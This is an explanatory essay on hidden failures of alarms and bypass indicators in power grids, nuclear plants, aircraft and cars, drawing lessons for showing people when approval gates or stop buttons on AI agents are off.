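FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, ran its part of the grid with a control system that sounded an alarm when a line or other major equipment developed a problem. On 14 August 2003, the day of the blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, the last valid alarm came in at 14:14, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. The alarm software then stopped working. No new alarms reached the operators' screens or the alarm log, so both looked as they would have if nothing were going wrong.

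The rest of the control system was mostly still working. It collected valid measurements and let the operators switch equipment. The Task Force points out that operators who know their alarms have failed can check the screens by hand, though this is slow. FirstEnergy's operators had no reason to do so because they didn't know their alarms had failed.

Other people knew that something was wrong:

- At 14:20 several remote consoles failed, and the system automatically paged an engineer in FirstEnergy's information technology department.
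- At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, telephoned the control room about a shared line that had briefly tripped five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it.
- At 14:41 the main server that ran the alarm software failed, and the system paged the engineer again.
- At 14:54 the backup server failed too, with another page.

At 15:05 the company lost a major line, and the operators didn't know. The Task Force found that for more than an hour nobody in the control room realized that the computers were malfunctioning, although the support staff were already trying to fix them. The operators even used their outdated data to discount what callers told them.

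A warning can work and still reach the wrong person. The pages went to an engineer who repaired servers, not to the operators who depended on the alarms. The engineer learned only that computers had failed, and at first neither he nor the operators knew that the alarms had stopped.

The Task Force notes that an alarm system can also warn people when it fails, but FirstEnergy's could not. A heartbeat signal from the alarm software to a separate monitor could have provided that warning. In an interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the Task Force criticised the company for having no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working.

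NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the industry's reliability council, states that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software. According to IT World Canada, the first clue came from the failing grid, which made the control centre's own lights flicker at 15:42. That was 88 minutes after the last alarm, so the two accounts differ by a few minutes.

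The same afternoon, an analyst at MISO, which oversaw the reliability of the regional grid, forgot to undo a bypass. MISO had a program that normally ran every five minutes to estimate the state of the whole network. At about 12:15 it gave a bad result because it had the wrong status for one line. The analyst switched off the program's automatic trigger to investigate, corrected the line's status, and had good results by 13:07. He then went to lunch without switching the trigger back on. Nobody noticed until about 14:40, roughly an hour and a half after he had fixed the problem.

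Even if the trigger had been switched back on at 13:07, the program would have stopped producing valid results after another line failed at 14:02. That line's status didn't reach the program automatically, so staff had to fix the problem before the program could produce a valid result. But with the trigger on, staff would probably have noticed the failure within minutes and could have started work on it half an hour earlier. The program returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

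#### Frozen windows and dark windows

In a nuclear control room, the equivalent of FirstEnergy's alarms is the annunciator, a set of small labelled windows above the control panels. Each window lights up, with a sound, when a particular fault occurs. On 13 December 1992, every overhead window at the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey stopped updating for about an hour and a half, so the windows stayed as they were whatever happened in the plant.

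In its inspection report, the NRC (1993) concluded that somebody on the shift had most likely pressed the wrong keys at a computer workstation. According to *Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993), an NRC notice to all US reactor owners, a switch was in the wrong position, so whatever the person typed went to a high-priority channel of the annunciator's computer. The mistyped characters happened to form a valid command that required more data, and the computer stopped sending updates to the windows while it waited for data that never came. The inspectors couldn't establish who had typed the characters, or whether it was an accident.

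They blamed the unnoticed loss partly on a design that gave other tasks priority over showing alarms and provided no indication of failure. The plant also hadn't trained its operators to check routinely that the system worked. An operator noticed the loss only because the control room also had a typewriter that printed each alarm, and at 9:26 p.m. he or she saw it print one whose window hadn't lit up.

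The NRC's *Augmented Inspection Team Dispatched to Salem Unit 2* (1992), a first notice with unverified figures, puts the freeze at 7:45 p.m., based on the failed computer's clock. The operators restarted the computer and had the windows working again within three minutes of the discovery. By these figures, about 97% of the outage passed before anyone noticed it, which is close to what the formulas for hidden failures would predict.

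The plant's emergency rules called for an alert if the windows were out for 15 minutes. The outage lasted 101 minutes, but nobody declared an alert because the plant had trained its operators to count from the moment of discovery, and by that count it lasted less than three. A company that logs each loss of an approval gate from the time somebody reports it will also understate how long the gate was out, and an auditor who relies on the log won't notice.

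Two months earlier, the Callaway plant in Missouri had lost its alarm windows in a more confusing way. Its operators knew something was wrong, but not how much. According to the NRC's *Callaway Loss of Annunciators Event* (1992), technicians replaced a failed power supply shortly before 1 a.m. on 17 October and then caused a short circuit, which blew the fuses on all four supplies serving the alarm contacts. Of the 683 windows, about 360 lit up and the others stayed dark. The shift supervisor concluded that the lit windows had failed and the dark ones still worked, since some power was evidently getting through.

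None of the alarm windows worked. A window that lost its power supply could either light up or go dark, depending on the type of alarm contact behind it. A dark window could therefore mean that all was well or that the alarm had failed, and the panel had no light to show a failed supply. The supervisor decided against declaring an alert, which would have brought in managers and technical experts, partly because he believed that half the system was still available. Two reactor operators had doubts but didn't press them.

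The technicians restored power at 1:56 a.m. To check the repair, the crew ran a lamp test, which lights every window, and took the result as proof that the annunciator worked, but the test checked only the bulbs. A test invoice has the same weakness if it takes its own branch through the code. After the repair, 163 windows still couldn't show an alarm, and the crew knew of problems with only five. The shift supervisor signed the repair off as complete, but the windows weren't all working again until 7:37 that evening. Engineers didn't realise that every window had been dead until 19 October, when they went through the recorded data.

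#### Faults that waited for a test

Some failures gave no sign. The NRC's 1993 notice to reactor owners describes one at Indian Point 3, in New York. It affected a backup system meant to start emergency feedwater pumps if the reactor failed to shut down when it should. In July 1992 a technician from the supplier loaded an unofficial copy of the software and, while adapting it to the plant, put a required 40-second delay in the wrong place. Under some conditions the pumps would no longer have started automatically, and nobody retested the logic properly afterwards.

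A six-monthly proof test found the mistake on 31 December, 176 days later, which is almost twice the average delay for a six-monthly test. A test straight after the technician's visit would have caught it the same day.

In March 1993, a technician at Maine Yankee restarted a control processor to clear flashing trouble lights. The restart disabled the diverse scram system, a separate means of shutting down the reactor and the closest equivalent in these cases to a stop button. An engineer discovered this the next day, and the plant restored the system by 16 March. The NRC notice attributes the mistake to a lack of training, but the order of events also matters, because the restart that disabled the system also cleared the lights that might have prompted someone to check it.

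### A mode that nobody noticed

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 broke off its approach to Miami because a light failed to confirm that the nose wheel was down. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, flew west over the Everglades and tried to sort out the problem. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in the summary of *Aircraft Accident Report. Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA, Miami, Florida*, three crew members and a fourth man in the cockpit became engrossed in it. The aircraft sank slowly into the swamp. Of the 176 people on board, 99 died in the crash and two more later. (The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a page from the aviation regulator, gives 112 deaths among 163 people, which doesn't match the investigators' count.)

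The autopilot had been holding the altitude. According to the aviation website Pilotfriend, a push on the control column could release altitude hold without switching off the whole autopilot. The aircraft had two autopilot computers, and one released altitude hold at a force of 15 pounds, the other at 20. If the captain leaned on his column with a force between 15 and 20 pounds, the first officer's display might have kept showing altitude hold as engaged after it was released, though nobody can be sure this happened.

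The NTSB's finding of probable cause, reproduced in This Day in Aviation's *29 December 1972*, was that the crew failed to monitor the flight instruments during the final four minutes of the flight and so missed the descent. The altimeters showed the true altitude throughout, but the first officer noticed that something was wrong only seconds before the impact.

This is mode confusion, as with Degani's cruise control, but it was caused more by where the crew were looking than by ambiguous indicators. They were looking into a dark landing gear lamp, which was a false alarm because the gear was down and the bulb had burnt out. Even with the safer kind of lamp, someone has to check a dark one, and here the check occupied everyone in the cockpit.

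Writers on automation often mention the Patriot missile system alongside these accidents. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts such shoot-downs at 18% of Patriot engagements in the war, which matches two out of eleven if the other nine were against enemy missiles.

Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, as the psychologist John Hawley explains in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Broadly, an operator must start each engagement in the semi-automatic mode, while in the automatic mode the system engages unless an operator stops it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator changes from a gate to a switch. One might guess that a crew thought the system needed their approval to engage, when they could only veto an engagement.

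In the public summary of its report, the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, doesn't say that any crew mistook one mode for the other. It found that the system's operating protocol "was largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The full report is classified, and the Board warns in the summary that there was often too little data to pin down exact causes. The published findings therefore don't rule out an unnoticed mode, but they give no reason to count the shoot-downs as examples of one.

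In the Board's account, people held the control but had little basis for using it well. The system classified one aircraft as an attacking anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The electronic means of identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and batteries had weak links to other air-defence units. The automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war there were nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

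An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. Even an accurate lamp showing the mode would not have corrected these problems. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible.

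### How far single cases reach

An accident report can show that a failure mechanism exists and how it unfolds. This is very useful because few designers would think to ask what happens if somebody mistypes a status request while a switch is in the wrong position. But a report can't show how often such failures happen, because investigators study a hidden failure only after somebody has found it, and closely only if it did harm or nearly did.

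Ibarra (1993) searched several databases for an NRC review, *Loss of Annunciator and Computer System Events*, and found 110 substantial losses of annunciators or plant computers between January 1985 and March 1993, or about 0.14 per reactor per year. Only 20 of them appeared in the event reports that plants file with the NRC. Ibarra says that operators were unaware of some of the losses, but not how many.

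His review also suggests that such losses seldom lead to accidents. The annunciator losses whose length he could determine lasted about two hours on average. He checked 319 reports of reactor trips from 1991 and 1992 and found none in which a dead warning window had kept an operator from preventing the trip. He concluded that losing the windows adds little risk, and the inspectors at Salem and Callaway found that the outages there had done no harm.

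That conclusion depends on the automatic systems that protect a reactor whether or not its operators are paying attention. More than half of the annunciator losses happened while the reactor was shut down or at low power, when many of those systems are off and people must do the systems' work by hand. Ibarra's risk calculations leave out shutdown. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions may also lack automatic protection, so the low risk he found at full power is a poor guide to the risk of an approval gate that has stopped working.

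It is also hard to tell from a single case whether a better display would have been enough. Salem is the best evidence that it can be, since the operators fixed the problem within minutes of learning about it. The blackout is less clear, because the Task Force's interim report also found that FirstEnergy did not routinely and effectively analyze what the next line failure would do to its network. Even with working alarms, the operators might have acted too late.

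On Eastern 401, a chime sounded in the cockpit as the aircraft left its altitude, and nobody reacted. Code7700, a pilot training site, accepts that the alert could have been better, but argues that any altitude alert works only if the crew acknowledge it and somebody has the job of dealing with it. We can't know from one flight whether that crew would have reacted to a clearer warning, but researchers can give many pilots the same hidden failure in a simulator and count how many notice.

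## Nuclear power: rules for showing bypassed safety systems, and an inspection of two plants

Regulators seldom have such experiments to draw on when they write a rule. In May 1973, six years before the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Atomic Energy Commission issued Regulatory Guide 1.47, according to a footnote in the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. The guide calls for an automatic indication in a nuclear plant's control room when someone has bypassed or deliberately disabled a safety system. The guide is the most direct precedent for showing that a human control over an AI system is off.

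IEEE 279, an engineering standard that the regulations incorporate, requires plants to indicate bypasses in the control room. The guide describes one way to do this, but it isn't itself a law. A plant may propose another way, since NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010), which announced a revised version, calls the guide "a method" that the staff consider acceptable. Still, engineers seem to have treated the guide as binding. Bagchi, Gupta and Mandava wrote in *The Design Of A Bypassed And Inoperable Status Monitoring System* (1985) that it "requires" every nuclear plant to have such a system. In NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (November 2015), the staff found nothing in the guide that needed changing.

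### What the guide asks for

A reactor's protection system detects dangerous conditions, then shuts the reactor down or starts emergency equipment. Plants usually have two or more separate sets of this equipment, called trains, so that if one fails, another can do the job. Staff take one train out of service to test or repair it while another stands by. If they forget to put it back, the plant keeps running normally, but a single failure can then leave it without a working train.

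The guide covers the protection system, the equipment that it starts or controls, and the supporting systems that both need. It calls for automatic indication when someone deliberately disables a redundant part of these systems, if the plant expects this to happen more than once a year. Schwencer (1984), who headed an NRC licensing branch, explains in *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* that the NRC included routine tests in this count. A system that staff disable for a test every three months therefore needs automatic indication, even if nobody ever bypasses it for another reason. Schwencer was writing to the company behind River Bend, a Louisiana plant that was seeking a licence.

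The colleagues at the invoice company raise the approval limit four times a year, which would be well over the threshold, but a bypass they needed once in five years would fall below it.

The threshold makes some sense. If people forget to end one bypass in forty, a bypass used four times a year will be forgotten about once every ten years, and one used every five years about once every two centuries. But people are probably more likely to forget the rare one, because they have no routine for ending it. They may also have left the company before anyone notices. The threshold also ignores how much harm a bypass could do. A lamp might be more important for a rare bypass that removes every approval gate at once than for a frequent one that affects only stationery orders.

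The guide is about deliberate acts, so it doesn't fully cover failures. At River Bend, the alarms the company had already designed also came on when a system lost its control power, when a valve was in the wrong position, or when a pump or its circuit breaker was unavailable. An operator who saw one would know the system was out of action, whether a colleague or a fault was responsible.

### A dispute about cooling water

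The River Bend letter is mostly about supporting systems. An emergency diesel generator needs cooling water, which a standby service water system supplies. If staff bypassed one train of that water system, the control room would show that the water was off but not that the diesel generator had lost its cooling. It also would not show the effect on the heat exchangers that remove heat from the reactor after a shutdown, or on the coolers in the rooms that house the emergency pumps. Likewise, when staff took a diesel generator out of service, the alarms for the equipment that relied on its electricity stayed off.

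The NRC staff wanted an alarm for every safety system that had lost something it needed, even if the system that provided it already had its own alarm. They relied on the definition of "operable" in the standard rules for plants of River Bend's type. Under that definition, a system is operable only if it and the power, cooling, instruments and other equipment it depends on can all perform their functions.

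The company objected that the diesel generator might still work, since the plant's ordinary water supply could cool it. The staff agreed that it might, but the ordinary supply was not built to safety standards, and the plant's accident analysis assumed that grid power would be unavailable. Operators could not count on the ordinary supply because it might be lost in the same accident.

They settled on a distinction between an inoperable system, which can't do its job, and a degraded one, which can do it only with help from equipment not qualified for use in an accident. According to the letter, operators should be able to tell the two apart, and they must see both continuously. The distinction makes sense under Degani and Heymann's criterion, because an operator might reasonably keep a degraded generator in reserve but would have to replace an inoperable one.

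An approval gate has supporting systems too. Suppose the invoice company's gate sends each request through a messaging service, and the service goes down. The gate's software is still running and its limit is still €5,000, so a lamp that monitors only the gate's software and limit would stay green. The gate is degraded if a colleague can carry requests to the finance manager on paper, and it may be inoperable if nobody can. In the second case, under the guide's approach, the gate's own lamp should change, as well as any lamp for the messaging service in the IT department.

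### Who switches on the lamp

The company offered to use spare lights on the panel to show which systems were degraded. An operator would see the alarm for the water system, look up the procedure and switch on the lights for the systems that depended on the water system. The staff liked the lights but wanted them to come on automatically.

Their main reason was evidence that people make mistakes when they track the status of safety systems by hand. The letter cites NUREG/CR-3621, a study for the NRC that rated tasks such as updating a status board or checking a redundant system as both very important and very prone to error. It found that written procedures reduced memory lapses but not all the other errors. According to the letter, staff errors had been disabling safety systems "at an excessive rate" for several years, even though the rules after Three Mile Island already required a second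 person to verify the status of components.

One NRC warning listed in the letter is about people who disabled equipment in the wrong reactor unit, train or system. A manual lamp would not reveal that mistake. Someone who means to disable train A but disables train B will switch on the lamp for train A, and the panel will then be wrong about both trains. An automatic lamp would show train B as disabled, which might prompt someone to ask why.

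The letter doesn't formally rank the ways of showing a bypass, but its comments make clear which ones the staff trusted:

| Display | What it depends on | The NRC staff's view in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic alarm for the whole safety system | Sensors, logic and wiring | Needed for bypasses expected more than once a year |
| System alarm that a person switches on | Someone remembering, and choosing the right system | May be enough where automatic indication is impractical, with a test before the system returns to service |
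| Lights for single pumps and valves | The operator working out what they mean for the system | Not acceptable as positive indication that a system is inoperable |
| Status board that people update | Someone remembering, and others checking | Very susceptible to human error |

The staff's view of single lights is less harsh than it may seem, because an operator in the middle of an emergency can't tell from one light whether the plant can still cool the core. A light that correctly shows a closed valve gives positive indication only of that valve. The feedwater lights at Three Mile Island were also correct, but at first they didn't help the operators.

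The staff also conceded that a plant can't afford to automate everything. Many components have no sensor, and NUREG/CR-3621 assumes that adding one to each would be impractical. The plant has to rely on a person to report changes to these components, so the test before a system returns to service is important. It can reveal a forgotten bypass even if no one remembered the lamp.

### Positive indication becomes a rule

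After Three Mile Island, the NRC also wrote a rule against displays that show only a command. NRC's *Task II.D*, part of its list of actions after the accident, called for changes to provide "positive indication of valve position". It applied to relief and safety valves on the reactor's cooling system, both in plants that already had an operating licence and in those applying for one. NRC's *References and Guidance* lists a later regulation titled "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position".

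The word "direct" rules out a light like the one that misled the operators in 1979. Guide 1.47 does less to prevent the same mistake. If an engineer wires a bypass lamp to the switch that bypasses a system, the lamp shows only the command given to the system. If someone then turns the switch back but a relay sticks, the lamp goes out while the system stays bypassed. A designer therefore needs both automatic indication and a measurement of the system's actual state.

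A correct indicator is also useless without electricity. NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (1997), which its staff use to review designs, calls for emergency power for the indicators of the relief valves and the block valves behind them. A loss of outside power can start an accident, and without emergency power the indicators would go dark when the operators needed them. Similarly, the status lamp of an AI agent's stop button should keep working during a network failure, because that failure might be the reason someone needs the button.

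### Choosing what to display

A plant has thousands of components, and none of these rules establishes which ones most need a display. NRC's *Task I.D*, also on the list of actions after the accident, proposed starting with an analysis of how accidents unfold. Engineers would use it to find out what operators must see to judge the plant's status unambiguously, and would then decide how to monitor the emergency equipment. The report NUREG/CR-2278 studied the monitoring requirements for that equipment.

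A designer could also rank components by how much losing each one raises the calculated frequency of core melt, then compare the ranking with the control room displays. The comparison might show, for example, that the top-ranked component is a hand-operated valve with no display, while pumps that hardly affect the risk have automatic alarms.

This may happen because designers add displays where signals are already available. A pump has a motor and a circuit breaker, so it already has an electrical signal and adding a lamp costs little, whereas a valve turned by hand has no wiring. Operators then get a good picture of the electrical equipment, but the plant's risk may lie elsewhere. Software designers could fall into the same habit. It is easy to show that the approval gate's server is running, because every server already reports this, but harder to show that the agent has no other route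 to the bank.

The ranking can be written as a small formula. Let F be the calculated frequency of core melt when everything is in its usual condition, and Fᵢ the frequency when component i is out of action. The importance of the component is then

Iᵢ = Fᵢ − F

If, for a fraction uᵢ of the time, the component is out of action and nobody knows, these outages add about uᵢ × Iᵢ to the risk. A display can reduce uᵢ but not Iᵢ, so even a perfect display adds almost no safety if the component hardly matters.

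Suppose the invoice company would lose an extra €200,000 a year to fraud if its gate on bank transfers were permanently off, and an extra €500 if its gate on card payments were. With a hidden unavailability of 0.05 for each gate, the expected losses are €10,000 and €25 a year. A lamp that showed every failure at once would prevent nearly all of these losses, so it would be worth buying for the bank transfers but hardly for the card payments.

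Ranking by importance alone also has a weakness, because u matters as much as I in the formula. If staff locked the imaginary plant's top-ranked valve in the right position and touched it once in ten years, its hidden unavailability might be tiny, and a less important valve that technicians moved every month might need a display more. The once-a-year threshold in Guide 1.47 has the opposite weakness, since it is based on how often people disable something and not on what happens if they forget to restore it. A designer would do better to use both I and u.

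Anyone with a plant's risk model and a list of its displays could make this comparison at a desk, before an accident. But an inspection of two plants couldn't show how common mismatches are, because other plants may have different layouts and equipment. It also wouldn't involve watching operators work, so it would give no evidence that they lose track of a valve without a display, or that a lamp would help them. The importance figures would come from a model of the plant, so a failure that the modellers left out couldn't raise any component's rank.

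### The case against more lamps

Operators have limited attention. If everything has a display so that no important valve is overlooked, each new lamp competes with the others and can hide a more important one or cause a false alarm. NUREG/CR-3621's criteria for a good monitoring system include that operators should not have to sift through irrelevant information and should rely on memory as little as possible.

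Following Guide 1.47 could itself confuse operators. Under the NRC's reading, a technician who bypasses one train of cooling water at River Bend sets off an alarm for the water, another for the diesel generator, and others for the equipment that needs either of them. All of these alarms are correct, but an operator who sees them at once might take them for several separate problems.

Showing the state of a system takes fewer lamps than showing the state of all its parts. NUREG/CR-3621 recommends a display of each safety system, train by train, that emphasises the effect on safety rather than the condition of the supporting equipment. The status of a single component needn't be visible all the time, but an operator who sees that a system is out should be able to find the responsible component quickly. The study also recommends a way to enter a component and see which systems its removal would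 impair. A technician could use that before starting work.

The River Bend panel already had part of this structure. Each safety system had an alarm above a grid of small lights, which engineers called an eggcrate. The lights showed which part of the system was unavailable. The operator could watch the alarms and check the grid only when an alarm came on.

Summarising has its own risk, because somebody must decide in advance how the status of each part affects the status of the whole system. NUREG/CR-3621 lists working out a system's status from the status of its components among the tasks in which people are especially likely to make errors. If a designer builds this reasoning into the panel's logic, operators don't have to do it themselves, but if the designer gets it wrong, every operator sees the same wrong answer. At River Bend, the logic left out the cooling water, and without the NRC's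 review the panel would have shown a diesel generator as available when it had lost its safety-grade cooling.

The need for a display also depends on what the plant is doing. A system that must be ready at full power may be legitimately out of service during a shutdown. If its alarm stays on for six weeks of maintenance, people learn to ignore it, so the study recommends that the display take the plant's operating mode into account. The invoice company could treat its test environment similarly. No real money moves there, and staff who saw a red banner there every day would learn to overlook the same banner on the live system.

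### Should a normal panel be dark?

Alarm panels generally follow the rule that every window stays dark when everything is normal and lights up only when something needs attention. Even on a panel as large as Callaway's, one lit window among dark ones is easy to find. If every healthy system had a green light instead, the operator would have to spot the one light that had gone out.

The drawback, as the lamp table above shows, is that when darkness means "normal", a dead bulb looks normal too. Engineers who prefer a dark panel therefore use a press-to-test lamp, which lights when pressed if the bulb works. How often people press it matters a lot. In the earlier example, the bulb and the gate each failed once in ten years. With a yearly test of both, the gate was off without anyone knowing for a fraction λ²T²/6 of the time, or about 15 hours a year. If someone presses the lamp every week and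 replaces a dead bulb straight away, T for this purpose is 1/52 of a year, and the 15 hours fall to about 20 seconds. The four-hour repairs then account for nearly all the time without a gate.

The calculation assumes that only the bulb can fail. Pressing the lamp usually sends current only through the bulb, so the test misses a broken sensor or a cut wire, as happened with Callaway's lamp test. A fuller test would deliberately bypass the system and check that the lamp came on, but nobody would do this every shift because it briefly takes the system out of service.

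A reasonable compromise is to keep the individual windows dark and add one green light that stays on as long as the panel has power and fresh data. The operator then checks one light instead of hundreds. On a computer screen, the timer that turns a stale icon grey does the same job. Neither will detect the failure of a single sensor, so the panel still needs occasional full tests. But with such a light, Salem's crew might have noticed much sooner that all their windows had frozen.

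### Two per cent

The NRC also tried to calculate whether the displays were worth their cost. A regulation issued after the accident requires applicants for new plants to "provide for automatic indication of the bypassed and operable status of safety systems". But 71 operating reactors had never committed to Guide 1.47. *Task I.D*, part of the NRC's catalogue of safety issues (NUREG-0933), considers whether those reactors should install a bypass display.

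NRC staff assumed that the display would reduce operator error by about 2% on average. In some plants they expected a modest improvement and in others none. They put this into risk models of two plants, Oconee 3 in South Carolina and Grand Gulf 1 in Mississippi, and scaled up the results:

| | Pressurised-water reactors | Boiling-water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors without a commitment to the guide | 47 | 24 |
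| Average remaining life | 28 years | 25 years |
| Fewer core melts per reactor-year | 0.00000087 | 0.00000039 |
| Radiation dose avoided per reactor-year | 5.9 man-rem | 7.1 man-rem |

A man-rem is a unit of collective dose equal to one rem received by one person. Over the remaining lives of all 71 reactors, the displays would have avoided about 12,000 man-rem. Multiplying the core-melt figures gives 0.0014, or roughly one chance in 700 that the displays would have prevented a core melt anywhere in the country.

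The cost was $48.6 million, nearly all of it for installation, at $644,500 a plant. Only $10,000 of that was for the alarms and indicators in the control room, and thirty miles of cable cost even less. The largest item, at $300,000, was for "electrical penetration limitations", presumably the shortage of sealed openings through which cables can enter the reactor building.

Dividing cost by benefit gives about $4,000 for each man-rem avoided. In 1995 the NRC adopted a value of $2,000 per man-rem for decisions of this kind. By that standard, ignoring inflation, the displays would have cost about twice what they were worth. The NRC gave the issue medium priority and closed it without new requirements for the older plants.

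This is weak evidence against bypass displays, because nobody had measured the 2%. The estimated benefit is roughly proportional to that figure, so the displays would have been worth about what they cost at 4%, and would have cost four times what they were worth at 1%. The NRC acknowledged that the real effect could vary widely. It also listed as a separate advantage that safety systems would probably spend less time out of action because of maintenance and tests. If the 2% doesn't include this, the estimate leaves out much of what a bypass display is for, since a display can help staff find a forgotten bypass during normal operation as well as help an operator in an emergency.

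The costs at nuclear plants carry over to AI systems even less than the benefits do. At River Bend, where the lights were already in the panel, the NRC staff thought that automating them would need little extra wiring and bring significant value. An approval gate for an AI agent needs no new wiring, and a programmer might add a banner showing the current limit in a few days. But attention is as scarce in an office as in a control room, so the argument about too many lamps applies just as much to software indicators, even when they cost almost nothing to add.

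### When the display itself degrades

Guide 1.47 dates from a time when each lamp had its own wire. Digital control rooms put many indicators on a few screens, and a fault in a sensor, network or computer can make a screen show wrong information that looks normal. A failing sensor can also make a properly working plant appear to have a problem, and operators may disturb the plant by responding.

NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, traces how a fault in the control equipment changes what the screens show, and so what operators believe and do. It draws on standards, experiments and reports of failures, and works through the example of a digital system that controls a reactor's feedwater. The resulting guidance is for reviewers, who check whether a design helps staff to detect degraded displays or controls and to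 manage the plant while they are degraded. Operators therefore need to know both the state of the plant and when their displays are unreliable.

The 1997 review criteria already applied the bypass rule to some of the systems that supply operators with information, as well as to the equipment that protects the reactor, so a plant that followed them would show when somebody had switched off one of those systems. The guidance on degraded displays is harder to satisfy, because the fault may be in the computer that would have to report it. An early draft of the study appeared in 2010, and the NRC added the guidance to its general rules for reviewing control rooms in July 2020. By the time the full study came out, companies were proposing new reactors whose control rooms would probably be entirely digital.

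## Rules for aircraft, road vehicles, weapons and AI systems

When someone bypasses a reactor's safety system, the operators have less protection than they think. When an autopilot disengages, the danger is instead that the pilots don't know they alone are flying the aircraft. Rules for aircraft and cars therefore concentrate on showing whether the automation is on, so that the people on board know what they have to do themselves.

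### Aircraft: the switch and the mode

The US rule on autopilots in large aircraft, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires the cockpit to show the current mode of operation. This includes armed modes, which take over once a condition is met, and reversions, in which the system drops back to another mode. Each pilot must be able to see the indications in all expected lighting.

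When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must also get a timely visual and audible warning that is distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. Loss of the autothrust, which controls engine power, requires only a caution, a less urgent alert.

The rule states, "Selector switch position is not an acceptable means of indication." The switch shows the mode the pilot selected, but the autopilot may have changed mode since. The version of FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* that took effect on 1 December 1978 already had this ban, though only for autopilots that could be coupled to navigation equipment. The ban was therefore in force nearly four months before a light that showed only a command misled the operators at Three Mile Island. eCFR's *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* has the same ban for large helicopters.

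A rule can exclude the switch without requiring a measurement of what the aircraft is doing. A screen driven by the autopilot's computer shows the computer's mode, which is the actual state of the autopilot but not of the aircraft. The computer may be in altitude hold while the aircraft sinks. *SE032*, a safety plan for autopilot design, therefore also calls for a signal to the crew when the aircraft's response differs significantly from the autopilot's commands. The FAA took up the plan by revising the rule and publishing an advisory circular. The rule has no clause on such a signal, so the circular, which is guidance, presumably covers it.

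Today's rule would only partly cover what may have happened on Eastern 401, where altitude hold could release while the rest of the autopilot stayed on. The mode display would have to show the change, but the rule requires a visible and audible warning only for the loss of the autopilot itself. The invoice company could make a similar mistake if its alarm sounds only when the approval gate is switched off. Raising the approval limit to €1 million would leave the gate on, so the alarm wouldn't sound.

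Each pilot has a button on the control wheel to disengage the autopilot, and that button can fail unnoticed too. The rule requires the manufacturer to assess what would happen if the autopilot didn't disengage on command. As a backup, the pilot can overpower the autopilot by force, which must not create a hazard. An AI agent's stop button has no such backup unless somebody builds one.

### Cars: showing and recording who is driving

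*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on motorways and similar roads. The driver may do other things but must be ready to take over. The regulation entered into force in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

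A dedicated light must show when the system is driving. It must be close to the driver's line of sight and noticeable from the corner of the eye. When the system switches off, the light goes out, and the car must also make a sound unless it had already sounded a request for the driver to take over.

A lamp that is lit while the system is on is safer than one that is lit while it is off, because a dead bulb only leads the driver to take the wheel. But if a screen froze with the light on, the switch-off sound would be the only sign that the system had switched off.

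The light must show the system's actual status, not just that the driver has pressed the button. If the driver presses the button when the system is unavailable, the car must display that it is unavailable. When the system switches off, the car must not fall back to a lesser function that keeps steering or holding a speed. The driver therefore never has to work out which partly automatic mode is still on, which is roughly the question Degani got wrong at his exit.

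The regulation also covers the fourth condition in the first table of this subject, a person who is absent or not looking. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have each shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the driver is unavailable or the car's sensors can't monitor two signs, the car starts a warning at once. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself with its hazard lights on.

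A recorder logs each activation, each deactivation and how the driver caused it, and each request for the driver to take over, with the reason. Each entry gives the time to within a second and the software version. The data must be retrievable after a crash and protected against tampering. The automation can't start unless the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails on the road, the car must normally ask the driver to take over.

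The invoice company could copy that last rule and let its agent pay only while the approval log is working. An auditor who found no entries for an afternoon would then know that the agent had made no payments, without having to check whether the log had been down.

Regulation 157 may become less important. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules are built around a safety case, in which the manufacturer must argue from evidence that its system is safe enough. A proposed amendment, UNECE's *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the new rules.

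### Turquoise lamps for people outside

A police officer who sees a driver watching a film can't tell from the roadside whether the car is driving itself. To show this, Mercedes-Benz has been testing turquoise lamps at the front and rear and in the door mirrors. The lamps stay lit while its automated driving feature is active.

The lamps' legal status in 2026 is a patchwork of permits:

- Germany has granted a special exemption for tests, according to Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz approved to test special marker lights for automated driving in Germany*.
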